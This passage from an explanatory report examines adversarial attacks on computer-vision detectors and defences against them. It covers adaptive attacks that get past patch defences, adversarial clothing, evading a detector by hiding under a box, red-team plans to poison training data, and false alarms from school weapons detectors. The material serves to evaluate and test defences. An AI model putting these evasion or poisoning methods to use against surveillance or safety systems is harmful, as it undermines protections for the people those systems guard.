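Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to pixel values.

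The proof relies on the fact that a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the cloud moves a distance d, the share of copies in the top class can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The worst case occurs when the boundary between the top class and the rest is flat and at right angles to the shift. The proof needs no assumptions about f, so it applies to a network of any size.

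With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 is a perturbation of size 1, which exceeds R. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 colour values, and if it changes each by 0.5, its size is √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43, so the guarantee does not cover stickers. A perturbation of size 0.58 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by only 0.4 of a brightness step, a tenth of what RobustBench allows.

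The defence also sacrifices a lot of accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer against perturbations of size 0.5 for 49 per cent of images, with an ordinary accuracy of 67 per cent. For perturbations of size 3, the guarantee covered 12 per cent of images and ordinary accuracy was 44 per cent. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the images harder to recognise.

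The program can only estimate p by sampling. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, it takes about 690 copies to establish that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Doing this for every frame from a camera that records 25 frames a second would require more than 17,000 runs of the model every second.

### Masks against patches

An adversarial patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a defence can limit the area of the change rather than its strength. Certified masking does this by covering parts of the image.

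Suppose an attacker can place one patch of up to 40 by 40 pixels anywhere in a picture. A defence program masks part of the picture in each of 36 positions, chosen so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is, and the model labels each masked picture. The patch cannot affect the label when it is fully covered, but which mask covers it is not known in advance. If all 36 labels agree, the program accepts that label. If they disagree, it adds a second mask, again in every position, to each masked picture that produced a minority label. A wrong label caused by the patch will change when the second mask covers the patch, while a correct label from a picture whose first mask hid the patch will stay the same, provided that the model can recognise the object behind any two masks. The program therefore accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and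 otherwise keeps the majority label.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker designed the patch. It fails if the patch is larger than the developer assumed, if there are two patches, or if two masks hide too much of the object. A patterned outfit defeats the method because a mask that covers the outfit also covers most of the person. Detectors pose a similar problem, since a mask made for a 40-pixel patch can completely hide a distant man who is 20 pixels wide. The method also requires at least 36 runs of the model per picture instead of one.

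### Training detectors against patterned clothing

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *PBCAT* that certified methods have so far handled only tiny perturbations and run slowly, which is truer of smoothing than of masking. They instead adapted adversarial training to detectors. Their method, patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT), changes the training images in two ways. It places a patch at a random spot on about half of the marked objects, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most. It also adds a faint perturbation of at most 4/255 to the whole image.

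The training images contained no adversarial clothing, so testing on clothing shows whether the defence works against attacks that were not in its training. Li and colleagues used two designs: AdvTexture, a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT, which resembles ordinary camouflage cloth. They rendered both on a computer model of a person and optimised every attack with full knowledge of the defence. The scores are Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people, out of 100.

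| Defence | Printed patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten earlier patch defences against each attack | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Best adversarial training with faint perturbations only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The second row brings the record of broken defences up to 2025. The ten earlier methods try to neutralise a patch, for example by finding and masking it or by smoothing out unusual features, and none scored above 6 against the clothing. Two of them did worse against the printed patch than the undefended detector, with scores of 24.1 and 19.3. Methods built for patches can be expected to fail against whole outfits, but a buyer who wants to stop intruders needs protection against both.

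PBCAT reduces accuracy only slightly on unaltered photographs of people, where its average precision was 95.4, compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector. According to Li and colleagues, training takes about as long as usual because the program uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights.

The faint perturbation was essential. Training with patches alone gave a score below 2 against either kind of clothing, and adding the faint perturbation raised the scores to 24.9 and 19.5. Choosing the squares by gradient accounted for the rest of the improvement. In a version with 16 squares, doubling the width of the training patches cut the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because the patches hid too much of the objects.

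The protection depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture, while with FCOS it scored 26.0 against AdvCaT and 55.1 against AdvTexture. Adversarial training with faint perturbations alone made FCOS easier to fool, reducing its score against the printed patch from 53.9 to 29.9. The evidence from real cloth is limited to four videos supplied by the designers of the clothing, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing and lighting usually weaken an attack. That is reasonable for attacks on the undefended detector, but digital tests do not show how often the defended one would miss a real person at 20 metres.

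### More sensors and more frames

A detector does not need retraining if another sensor supplies the missing evidence. A thermal camera can find a man in the dark or in a shirt patterned to fool the detector. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can therefore help against adversarial attacks, unusual conditions and physical concealment.

How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' outputs. Suppose a colour camera misses 30 per cent of intruders and a thermal camera independently misses 20 per cent. If either camera can raise the alarm, 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, of intruders get through, but the guards receive both cameras' false alarms. If both cameras must detect an intruder to raise the alarm, false alarms become rare but 44 per cent of intruders get through.

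Colour and infrared cameras often do not fail independently. Heavy rain can spoil both pictures, and a closed cardboard box hides a man from both cameras, at least until his body heat warms the cardboard. An attacker can also use patterns that work against both. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the two cameras as a warning, so that a guard would check the screen if the infrared camera showed a warm, upright shape where the colour camera found nobody. They give no figures for how often this check would work, and warn that defences that succeed with one sensor often fail with other cameras or at other distances.

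Tracking over time can also help. If a man walks into view and then pulls a box over himself, his tracked path ends in the middle of open ground, beside a box that was not there before. A system could raise an alarm whenever a path ends somewhere a person could not have left the scene. Dela Cruz and colleagues similarly propose looking for broken paths and sudden changes of identity. But if a man enters the scene already under the box, the tracker never starts a path for him. It would catch him only if it followed every moving object, whatever its label.

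### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

A system can also abstain and pass an image to a person when the image differs too much from the training images. This mainly defends against snow, new places and odd angles, where the developer does not know in advance what will go wrong.

The simplest version of this defence abstains when the model's confidence score is low, so it fails if the model stays confident when it is wrong, as the Air Force's missile recogniser did. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90 per cent confidence, though the images still looked like noise to people. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while photographs of one class varied in roughly 20, so the network confidently calls vastly more images cats than people would. For the most robust of the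 18 networks they tested, the images varied in fewer dimensions, but still far more than the photographs did.

CLIP has a similar weakness. Photographs score about 0.3 for similarity to a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25, so a cut-off between them would leave little margin. Images optimised from noise scored above 0.6, so any minimum score that admits the photographs would also admit these images.

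Optimised noise does not occur naturally on roads, so these results are stronger evidence against abstention as a defence against computed attacks than as a defence against weather. Other versions of abstention compare an image's features with those of the training images instead of relying on the confidence score. An attacker who knows how the comparison works can design an image to fool it too.

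Abstaining is also harder for detectors, because a detector that misses a person produces no box or score on which to abstain. The system instead has to judge whether the whole frame is unfamiliar, with a very low false alarm rate. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary frames, a camera that checks one frame a second will send guards 864 frames a day unnecessarily. If snow makes every frame unfamiliar, the guards will have to watch the screen all night. This is safer than relying on a detector that misses people, but an operator who bought the system to reduce staffing will still need the guards.

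### Retraining after a failure

The usual remedy for a known failure is to retrain the system on new images. This works for conditions that last or come back, such as winter or a new region, and for tricks that an opponent keeps using, such as the truck paint that Ukrainian developers say they are adapting to.

The new images are hard to collect because a detector does not report what it misses. If drones fly over 200 striped trucks in a week and the detector reports 5 per cent of them, the developers get ten images unless people search the rest of the footage. Developers can produce simulated images faster, but these may lack whatever caused the failure.

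A retrained model may also learn less than its developers hope. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on unusual poses, it improved mainly on the objects in the new training images. Retraining can also damage existing abilities, so developers must test the model again after every update or risk replacing a known fault with an unknown one. An opponent who expects the developers to train on field images can plant misleading ones, moving from evading the model to poisoning its training data.

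### Which defences are worth the price

Adversarial training is the only defence here that has withstood years of attempts to break it on a public test. It is worth using for a service that accepts uploaded images from users with a motive to alter them. It is not worth using for most fixed cameras, because the eight-point loss in accuracy would cause errors every day, while an attack may never happen. Randomised smoothing is even harder to justify outside research, because its guarantee covers only changes too small to matter at a gate.

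PBCAT takes little enough compute that an operator who is already training a person detector has good reason to try it, or something like it, against printed patterns. It should make evasion harder, but not rare, and the operator would have to measure its effect on the detector in use. Certified masking suits a narrower case, such as a close-up picture of one large object where the main worry is a sticker of limited size.

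Retraining on local images, with a person on call for the first winter, is probably the most worthwhile defence against weather and new surroundings. Against someone who hides under a box, a motion sensor and a guard who checks its alarms seem more promising than changing the detector, but they bring back the false alarms and wages that the detector was supposed to avoid.

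## How brittleness is tested

An operator who installs PBCAT at a guard post still has to find out how often it misses people there. The cheapest tests are the least like a guard post. From least to most realistic, developers can use held-out images, stress benchmarks, simulated scenes, filmed objects, and field trials against people trying to defeat the system.

### Held-out images

Held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a score on them can be a poor estimate of performance at a particular site. Suppose 2 per cent of the people in a collection are standing in snow, and a detector finds 40 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the rest. It would find about 94 per cent of the people in the held-out images, but only 67.5 per cent at a border post where half the people are in snow. The developers could report results for snow separately, but a test set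 of 1,000 people would contain only about 20 in snow. Finding 8 of those 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent.

A random split can also put near-copies of training images in the test set. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the next for testing, the test rewards memorisation. Developers can avoid this by reserving whole sites for testing, as Beery, Van Horn and Perona did with their camera traps.

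Held-out images rarely include anyone trying to hide from the detector. They are still useful, because a model that fails on them is unlikely to do better elsewhere, and because developers can use them to check quickly whether retraining has broken something that used to work.

### Stress benchmarks and simulated scenes

Stress benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and ObjectNet consist of deliberately difficult images. They are useful for comparing models and finding which changes a model is brittle to. They can't show how often a model will fail at a real site, because no real site has the same mixture of fog, blur and odd angles. They also contain only the difficulties their designers thought of. For example, none of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions resembles a person hiding under a box.

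In a simulated scene, the tester can change one thing at a time. With a good simulator, a tester could find out whether the sensor, the angle or the number of missiles had made the Air Force's recogniser fail. The tester could also render the same walk towards a camera with and without a patterned coat, whereas a real person could never repeat the walk exactly. But a simulator cannot reveal a failure that depends on something its makers left out, such as the glare of a floodlight on wet cloth.

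### Attacks designed for the defence

A test of a defence can be misleading at any level of realism if the attacker ignored the defence. Suppose that a program D alters each image before the detector receives it. A standard attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss J(x + δ, y), as if D did not exist. An adaptive attack instead maximises

J(D(x + δ), y)

LGS, a patch defence from 2019, is a simple example of D. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that LGS assumes patches vary more sharply from pixel to pixel than ordinary images do, and smooths the areas where it finds such variation. An attacker who knows this can penalise sharp variation when computing the patch, and look for a softer one that LGS won't smooth. If D includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can substitute a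 similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If D is random, the attacker can average over many runs, as expectation over transformation does with viewing conditions.

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences on 11 detectors, using patches from 13 published attacks. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision on people under attack was 30.7 out of 100. These are the results for the three best defences and the weakest in the worst case:

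| Defence | Average over detectors and attacks | Worst combination of detector and attack |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three have nearly the same averages, but an attacker who can choose the patch can pick one that is more effective than average. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

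The attackers in this comparison had full knowledge of each detector but did not account for the defence. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against the defences themselves, the attacks could "substantially bypass" them, although defences with complex or random components resisted relatively well. The table therefore probably overstates how well the defences protect against an attacker who has studied them.

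How defences rank also depends on how success is measured. Some earlier studies scored defences on how accurately they located the patch. NAPGuard did this best and NutNet was only average, yet attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Perhaps a defence can stop a patch from working by covering part of it, and so does not need to trace its exact outline.

### GARD's testbed and toolbox

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme tried to make rigorous tests of this kind easier to run. According to its programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, defences tend to work only against particular attacks, and evaluations often use simplistic measures that may have little to do with security. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google had released a set of free tools.

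The main tool is Armory, a testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks in set scenarios. They can then change the scenario and repeat the test to see whether the defence works only under the conditions its developers had in mind. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD. Besides attacks on finished models, the library covers poisoning and attempts to copy a model or learn about its training data.

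Shared tools let two laboratories run the same attack with the same settings. That would help because two teams got very different scores for the Thys patch on the same detector. But a library can contain only attacks that somebody has already written, so a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. A person usually has to devise that attack. To teach this skill, Google contributed to GARD a collection of defences known to be broken, which DARPA calls "test dummies". Researchers practise by finding out what is wrong with them.

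GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for it that year and nothing for the next, and DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A DARPA official said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". The article gives no test results for them.

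### APRICOT's photographs of real patches

The release also included APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of printed patches. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) at the research organisation MITRE describe it in *APRICOT*. Each patch was meant to make a detector report one of ten objects that wasn't there, such as a person, a cat or a suitcase. The team computed 60 patches, one round and one square for each object and each of three detectors, and printed them 10 inches (25 centimetres) across on matt card.

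In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers each took three patches to at least five public places and photographed them with their phones. They varied the distance, angle and lighting, and about a quarter of the photographs show a patch that isn't lying flat.

Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported an object there with a confidence score above 0.30. The reported box had to overlap the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10 and be no more than twice the patch's size, so that detecting a bench under the patch would not count. For comparison, they also pasted each patch digitally into 15 COCO photographs. The results below are for patches used against the detector they were made to attack.

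| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |

For RetinaNet, the digital test overstated the attack's success in photographs more than tenfold. Patches made for Faster R-CNN also made RetinaNet detect the intended object less often in photographs (5 per cent) than in digital tests (37 per cent).

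Braunegg and colleagues treat the digital results as an upper limit for the physical ones, but one of their physical results exceeds that limit. Patches made for SSD caused Faster R-CNN to detect the intended object in 8 per cent of digital tests and 14 per cent of photographs. The difference might be chance, because the 331 photographs show only 20 patches, and a few that happened to work well could account for much of it.

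It is hard to tell how much of the overall drop comes from printing and photography, because the patches also differed in size. The pasted patches covered 5 to 25 per cent of the picture, whereas the photographed ones generally covered about 2 per cent, and larger patches worked better in the digital tests. An attacker could print a bigger patch or put it closer to the camera. The volunteers were not trying to maximise the patch's effect, so the 17 per cent figure reflects casual use and may be well below what a determined person could achieve.

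The figures for "any object" have a different weakness. The detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so a plain coloured card might have caused some of the same false alarms. Only photographs of such cards could separate the effect of a patch's shape from the effect of its computed pattern.

Other researchers have used the collection to test defences. *Segment and Complete* (2021) adds the exact outline of every patch and reports that a defence of the same name works on the photographs. When Zheng and colleagues later compared defences, its average precision had a mean of 60.9 and a worst case of 20.6. However good its photographs are, a fixed collection cannot include patches designed to defeat later defences. The patches in this one were printed in 2019, and the defence dates from 2021.

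Zheng and colleagues also filmed 30 types of newer patch at distances of up to 9 metres, under five levels of light and from a range of angles. The patches became less effective with distance. Defences scored 30 to 50 per cent lower when the patch faced the camera to within 30 degrees than at other angles, so an average over all angles overstates how well a defence works against an intruder walking straight towards the camera. The team recorded only 540 frames, or 18 per type of patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

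### SABER's field exercises

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to test military systems against an opponent in the field who can watch a patch fail and try something else. It will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, and use it to test ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

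DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that earlier studies mostly gave the attacker direct control of the model's input and full knowledge of its weights. Their results are therefore an upper bound on what an attacker can do, and nobody knows how close to it an attacker would get in the field, with glare, bad weather and a moving camera. Bastian (2025), the Army officer who manages the programme, writes in slides of the same title that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

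As far as public evidence shows, the premise holds for computed attacks on military systems, but it does not hold for every kind of attack. The Marines beat a military prototype outdoors without computing anything, and Wang and colleagues found a computed pattern that worked every time against one function of a commercial car.

#### Two exercises over two years

SABER lasts 24 months and has four stages. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month exercise on each of the two kinds of machine, and ends with two months of writing up.

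| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| System under attack | Self-driving ground vehicle | Self-flying rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, GPS, radar, lidar | Colour camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| What the red team tries to do | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make more missions fail |

Each exercise consists of four experiments lasting about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to provide a baseline for the others.

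DARPA confirms in SABER's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team has to deal with several sensors at once. This is harder than the task most laboratories set themselves, because a printed pattern that fools a colour camera does not affect radar or lidar. However, the speed measure may make the attacks look more dangerous than they are. The red team scores a success even if the vehicle sensibly slows down because its camera and radar readings conflict.

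The red team may also attack the system long before it reaches the field. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and training pipeline around it. The red team may corrupt training images or use a cyber attack to change the model's weights. It is not allowed to simply hack the steering, because the purpose is to test the parts that depend on AI.

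#### How much the attacker knows

DARPA plans to compare four levels of attacker access: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. Gray-box means partial knowledge of the system. Hidden-box presumably means that the attacker cannot even submit images and see the system's outputs, since DARPA uses the term, without defining it, in an FAQ reply about "no box" access.

According to the call for proposals, the red team will start without passwords, planted back doors or the model's weights. The FAQ adds that the organisers will provide different amounts of information in different tests. Comparing the results could be the most useful part of the programme. If an attack halves a vehicle's speed only when the team has the weights, the army should worry first about keeping them secret, but secrecy will help little if the attack also works without them.

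#### A score for the red team

DARPA measures success with a formula it calls AI red team effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add to 1. The target is a rise of 40 per cent over the baseline by the last experiment.

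Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres per hour, so P is 0.6, and that the time T is 0.5 and the cost C is 0.3. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the effectiveness is 1/(0.3 + 0.125 + 0.075), or 2. If the team then halves the time and the cost, the effectiveness rises by 25 per cent to 2.5, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The score is reasonable for a red team, since a cheap attack is a greater threat than an expensive one. But someone who wants to know how safe the vehicle is would need P by itself and the number of runs used to measure it.

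The red team will share what it learns with the people who build the vehicles and drones, but improving those machines is outside the programme's scope.

#### Progress by October 2026

DARPA originally told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. A DARPA award notice under the programme's name lists a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware announced that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests (Kitware, 2026).

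If the 24 months began with the BAE contract, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. The first experiments may be over, but no results appear to be public. Any results may stay unpublished, because participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

### The TORVICE trial in Australia

Australia, Britain and the United States held a field trial called TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment) under their AUKUS defence pact. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, according to Savage (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes. The machines included the Viking, a six-wheeled British vehicle that can carry 750 kilograms.

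According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), unarmed British and American vehicles stood in for missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles. Australian scientists then used electronic warfare against them, aimed lasers at their optical sensors, and interfered with their positioning and timing signals. The organisers wanted to know whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network.

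The department says that the three countries "successfully demonstrated" the technology, but does not say how many missions failed, with or without attacks. Even those numbers would reveal little about brittleness, because a mission can fail without a recognition error. A laser that blinds a camera causes a sensor failure, and a vehicle that loses its position may still recognise every object around it. TORVICE is therefore stronger evidence that armed forces can run such a trial than that their recognition systems would withstand the attacks.

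### The statistics of eight Marines

The Marines' exercise at least comes with a count: eight tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. That does not mean the true evasion rate was 100 per cent. If each Marine independently had a chance p of getting through, the chance that all eight would do so is p⁸. The usual 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which this result would occur only one time in 20:

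p⁸ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

If the true rate were below 69 per cent, eight out of eight would be a surprising result. This is a strong finding for such a small exercise, but it applies only to that robot on that day.

But the attempts were hardly independent. Two Marines somersaulted and two shared a box. If each pair counts as one attempt, there were six, and the bound falls to 0.05^(1/6), or 61 per cent. The eight also faced the same robot in the same place and may have learned from one another's attempts, so the dependence could go further. If a fault that day made the robot miss everybody, the exercise was a single successful trial, and the bound falls to 5 per cent.

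The bound also doesn't cover tactics that nobody tried. If one of ten ways of approaching a sensor works 90 per cent of the time and the other nine never work, someone who picks one at random gets through 9 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for someone who has found the right one. The Marines had watched the robot for six days and chose their own tricks, so their rate is closer to that of someone who has found the right approach. It would not apply to strangers arriving at the same traffic circle.

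The bound also doesn't apply to another site or a later version of the system. A moving box might stand out more on open ground, and a developer could quickly make the box useless by adding a motion alarm. More attempts against the 2010s prototype would reduce the uncertainty about that prototype but wouldn't make it a better guide to a system on sale in 2026. The result does show that people without technical tools can find a way past a detector within a day, and any buyer should expect this to happen again until a test suggests otherwise.

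The eight successes leave open whether the tricks made any difference. To test this, the organisers could have chosen four Marines at random to walk up normally and had the other four use tricks. If the robot had then detected all four walkers and missed all the others, luck would be a poor explanation. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, so if the robot was going to detect the same four Marines whatever they did, there was only a one in 70 chance that those four would be the ones chosen to walk normally.

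A defender needs many attempts to show that evasion is rare. Even if every attempt fails, it takes 59 independent attempts to show with 95 per cent confidence that the evasion rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent. These must be serious attempts by people who have had time to study the system, because tests on ordinary passers-by would not measure how well it detects people trying to evade it.

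## Recognition systems in civil security

A school could use 299 staged attempts to measure how often its gun detector misses a gun, but not how often it raises a false alarm over the far larger number of students who carry a phone, a snack or a clarinet. Most pictures in a laboratory test set contain something to find, while almost nobody outside a school is armed. A false alarm at a school can bring police with drawn guns, and the few people who do carry a weapon have good reason to hide it.

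### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a million people walk past a detector and ten of them are armed. The detector reports 95 per cent of the armed people and 0.1 per cent of the unarmed ones:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

In this example, the detector wrongly flags only one unarmed person in 1,000, yet fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. This is because the base rate, the share of people who are armed, is only one in 100,000. Detecting every gun would add only half a real alarm per million people screened. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one unarmed person in 105,000. Raising the threshold would bring the false alarm rate closer to that level, but the detector would miss more guns.

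"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of harmless people who set off an alarm (0.1 per cent here) or the share of alarms that are false (99 per cent). A seller could truthfully quote the first figure and a critic the second.

CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports figures that Baltimore's city schools gave at a council hearing. Students at 27 high schools enter through scanners made by Evolv. The scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for about 30 per cent of them, or 4,200. Items such as laptops and drink cans cause nearly all of these alerts. At that rate, the scanners would raise about 750,000 alerts over a 180-day school year. They found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

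The scanners may have found nothing because they deterred students from bringing weapons, as a school official suggested. They would also have found nothing if hardly any students had ever brought weapons, or if the scanners had missed the ones that came in. Sending testers through with hidden weapons would at least show how likely the scanners are to miss one.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

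The Baltimore County school system uses Omnilert software to search its security camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old with a bag of Doritos was waiting with three friends for a lift outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), Omnilert issued an alert at 7.04 pm. By 7.06, two of the district's safety officials and a police employee had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officers arrived at 7.23. They pointed guns at the students, then handcuffed and searched the boy with the crisps.

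Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which can make a user overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video and talking to the police. Fifteen people had received the alert, and the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people should receive alerts.

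The students sued the school board, the county, Omnilert and several officials in 2026. They allege in their complaint that the alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent and that Omnilert's monitoring staff approved the image before forwarding it, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

A score of 90 per cent could be accurate on a test collection in which half the pictures show a gun, where a picture with that score is nine times as likely to show a gun as something else. But if only one in 100,000 of the objects that students hold at a school is a gun, the odds that a picture with the same score shows a gun are about 9 to 100,000, far below a 90 per cent chance.

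It isn't clear what the software reacted to. An Omnilert spokesperson quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it. The inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand rather than the bag. Photographing someone in the same place and light holding the bag, a phone or nothing would help to separate these explanations. Unless the poor evening light was to blame, the mistake looks like an ordinary false alarm rather than brittleness.

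The student's grandfather suspects racial bias because the boy is Black. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race. That reasoning is weak because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with dark skin in dim light. Only a comparison of false alarms across groups could show whether this one does.

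The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police. The lawsuit treats the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. This slightly overstates the number of false positives, because a correct alert for a police officer's holstered pistol, or an alert for a toy gun, might not need a police response. Still, the proportion is about what one would expect from the base rate.

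WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports the students' lawyer as saying that the county gets 12 false positives a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If each supplied one frame a second for ten hours, the software would check 342 million frames a day, and 12 false alarms would be one in 28.5 million frames. No laboratory test set is large enough to measure a rate that low, yet at that rate the county would still get a false alarm almost every hour of the working day.

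### Guns that cameras cannot see

Antioch High School in Nashville was also using Omnilert in January 2025, when a student killed a 16-year-old in the cafeteria and then himself. Omnilert told Undark that he had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). If so, a guard watching the same screens would have missed it too, and the system failed because the gun was concealed, not because its recognition was brittle. A survivor's lawsuit contrasts the outcome with Omnilert's advertised promise of "unparalleled reliability", according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

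An executive of ZeroEyes, a competitor, told FOX 2 Detroit (*Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*) that the ZeroEyes system detects only brandished weapons, but that attackers have usually brandished theirs on the way in. The Antioch student, however, went to a toilet first and then fired ten shots in 17 seconds. Even if the system had sent an alert within five seconds, as the industry advertises, police would have had too little time to intervene.

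ZeroEyes has analysts check each detection before anyone calls the police, but they did not prevent a lockdown at a Florida middle school when the software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs quotes a message from the principal warning parents about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle. An analyst looking at a single still might well make the same mistake as the software.

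The company's own figures give little indication of accuracy. ZeroEyes told KTNV, for *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far that calendar year and that more than 160 had led police to apprehend someone. That is about 4 per cent of alerts, but an apprehension need not involve a real gun, and some of the other alerts may have been correct. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that such algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

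### The case against Evolv

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. Evolv had claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, and that schools could cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors. The complaint listed both missed weapons and false alarms. In October 2022, for example, a scanner at a school in Utica, New York, reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50 per cent.

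In 2023 Evolv introduced another setting meant to find more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could set harmless items aside by hand. According to the complaint, this made the system more like a cheaper metal detector.

Evolv's settlement with the FTC forbids the company to misrepresent its products' accuracy, speed, labour costs or test results, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv settled the allegations before a trial could establish whether they were true. The FTC addressed Evolv's claims about its scanners but did not set a minimum detection rate.

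Evolv's scanners belong with gun-detecting cameras because both have a base-rate problem, although they work differently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes the complaint as saying that the scanners detect only metallic things. A knife that gets past one is therefore not evidence of how brittle computer vision is.

### Hiding a face

People also have lawful reasons to avoid recognition, for instance at a protest. A face recognition system first finds a face in the picture. It then turns the face into a list of numbers, compares that list with those of known people, and reports a match if two lists are similar enough. A person can try to prevent the system from finding the face or from matching it.

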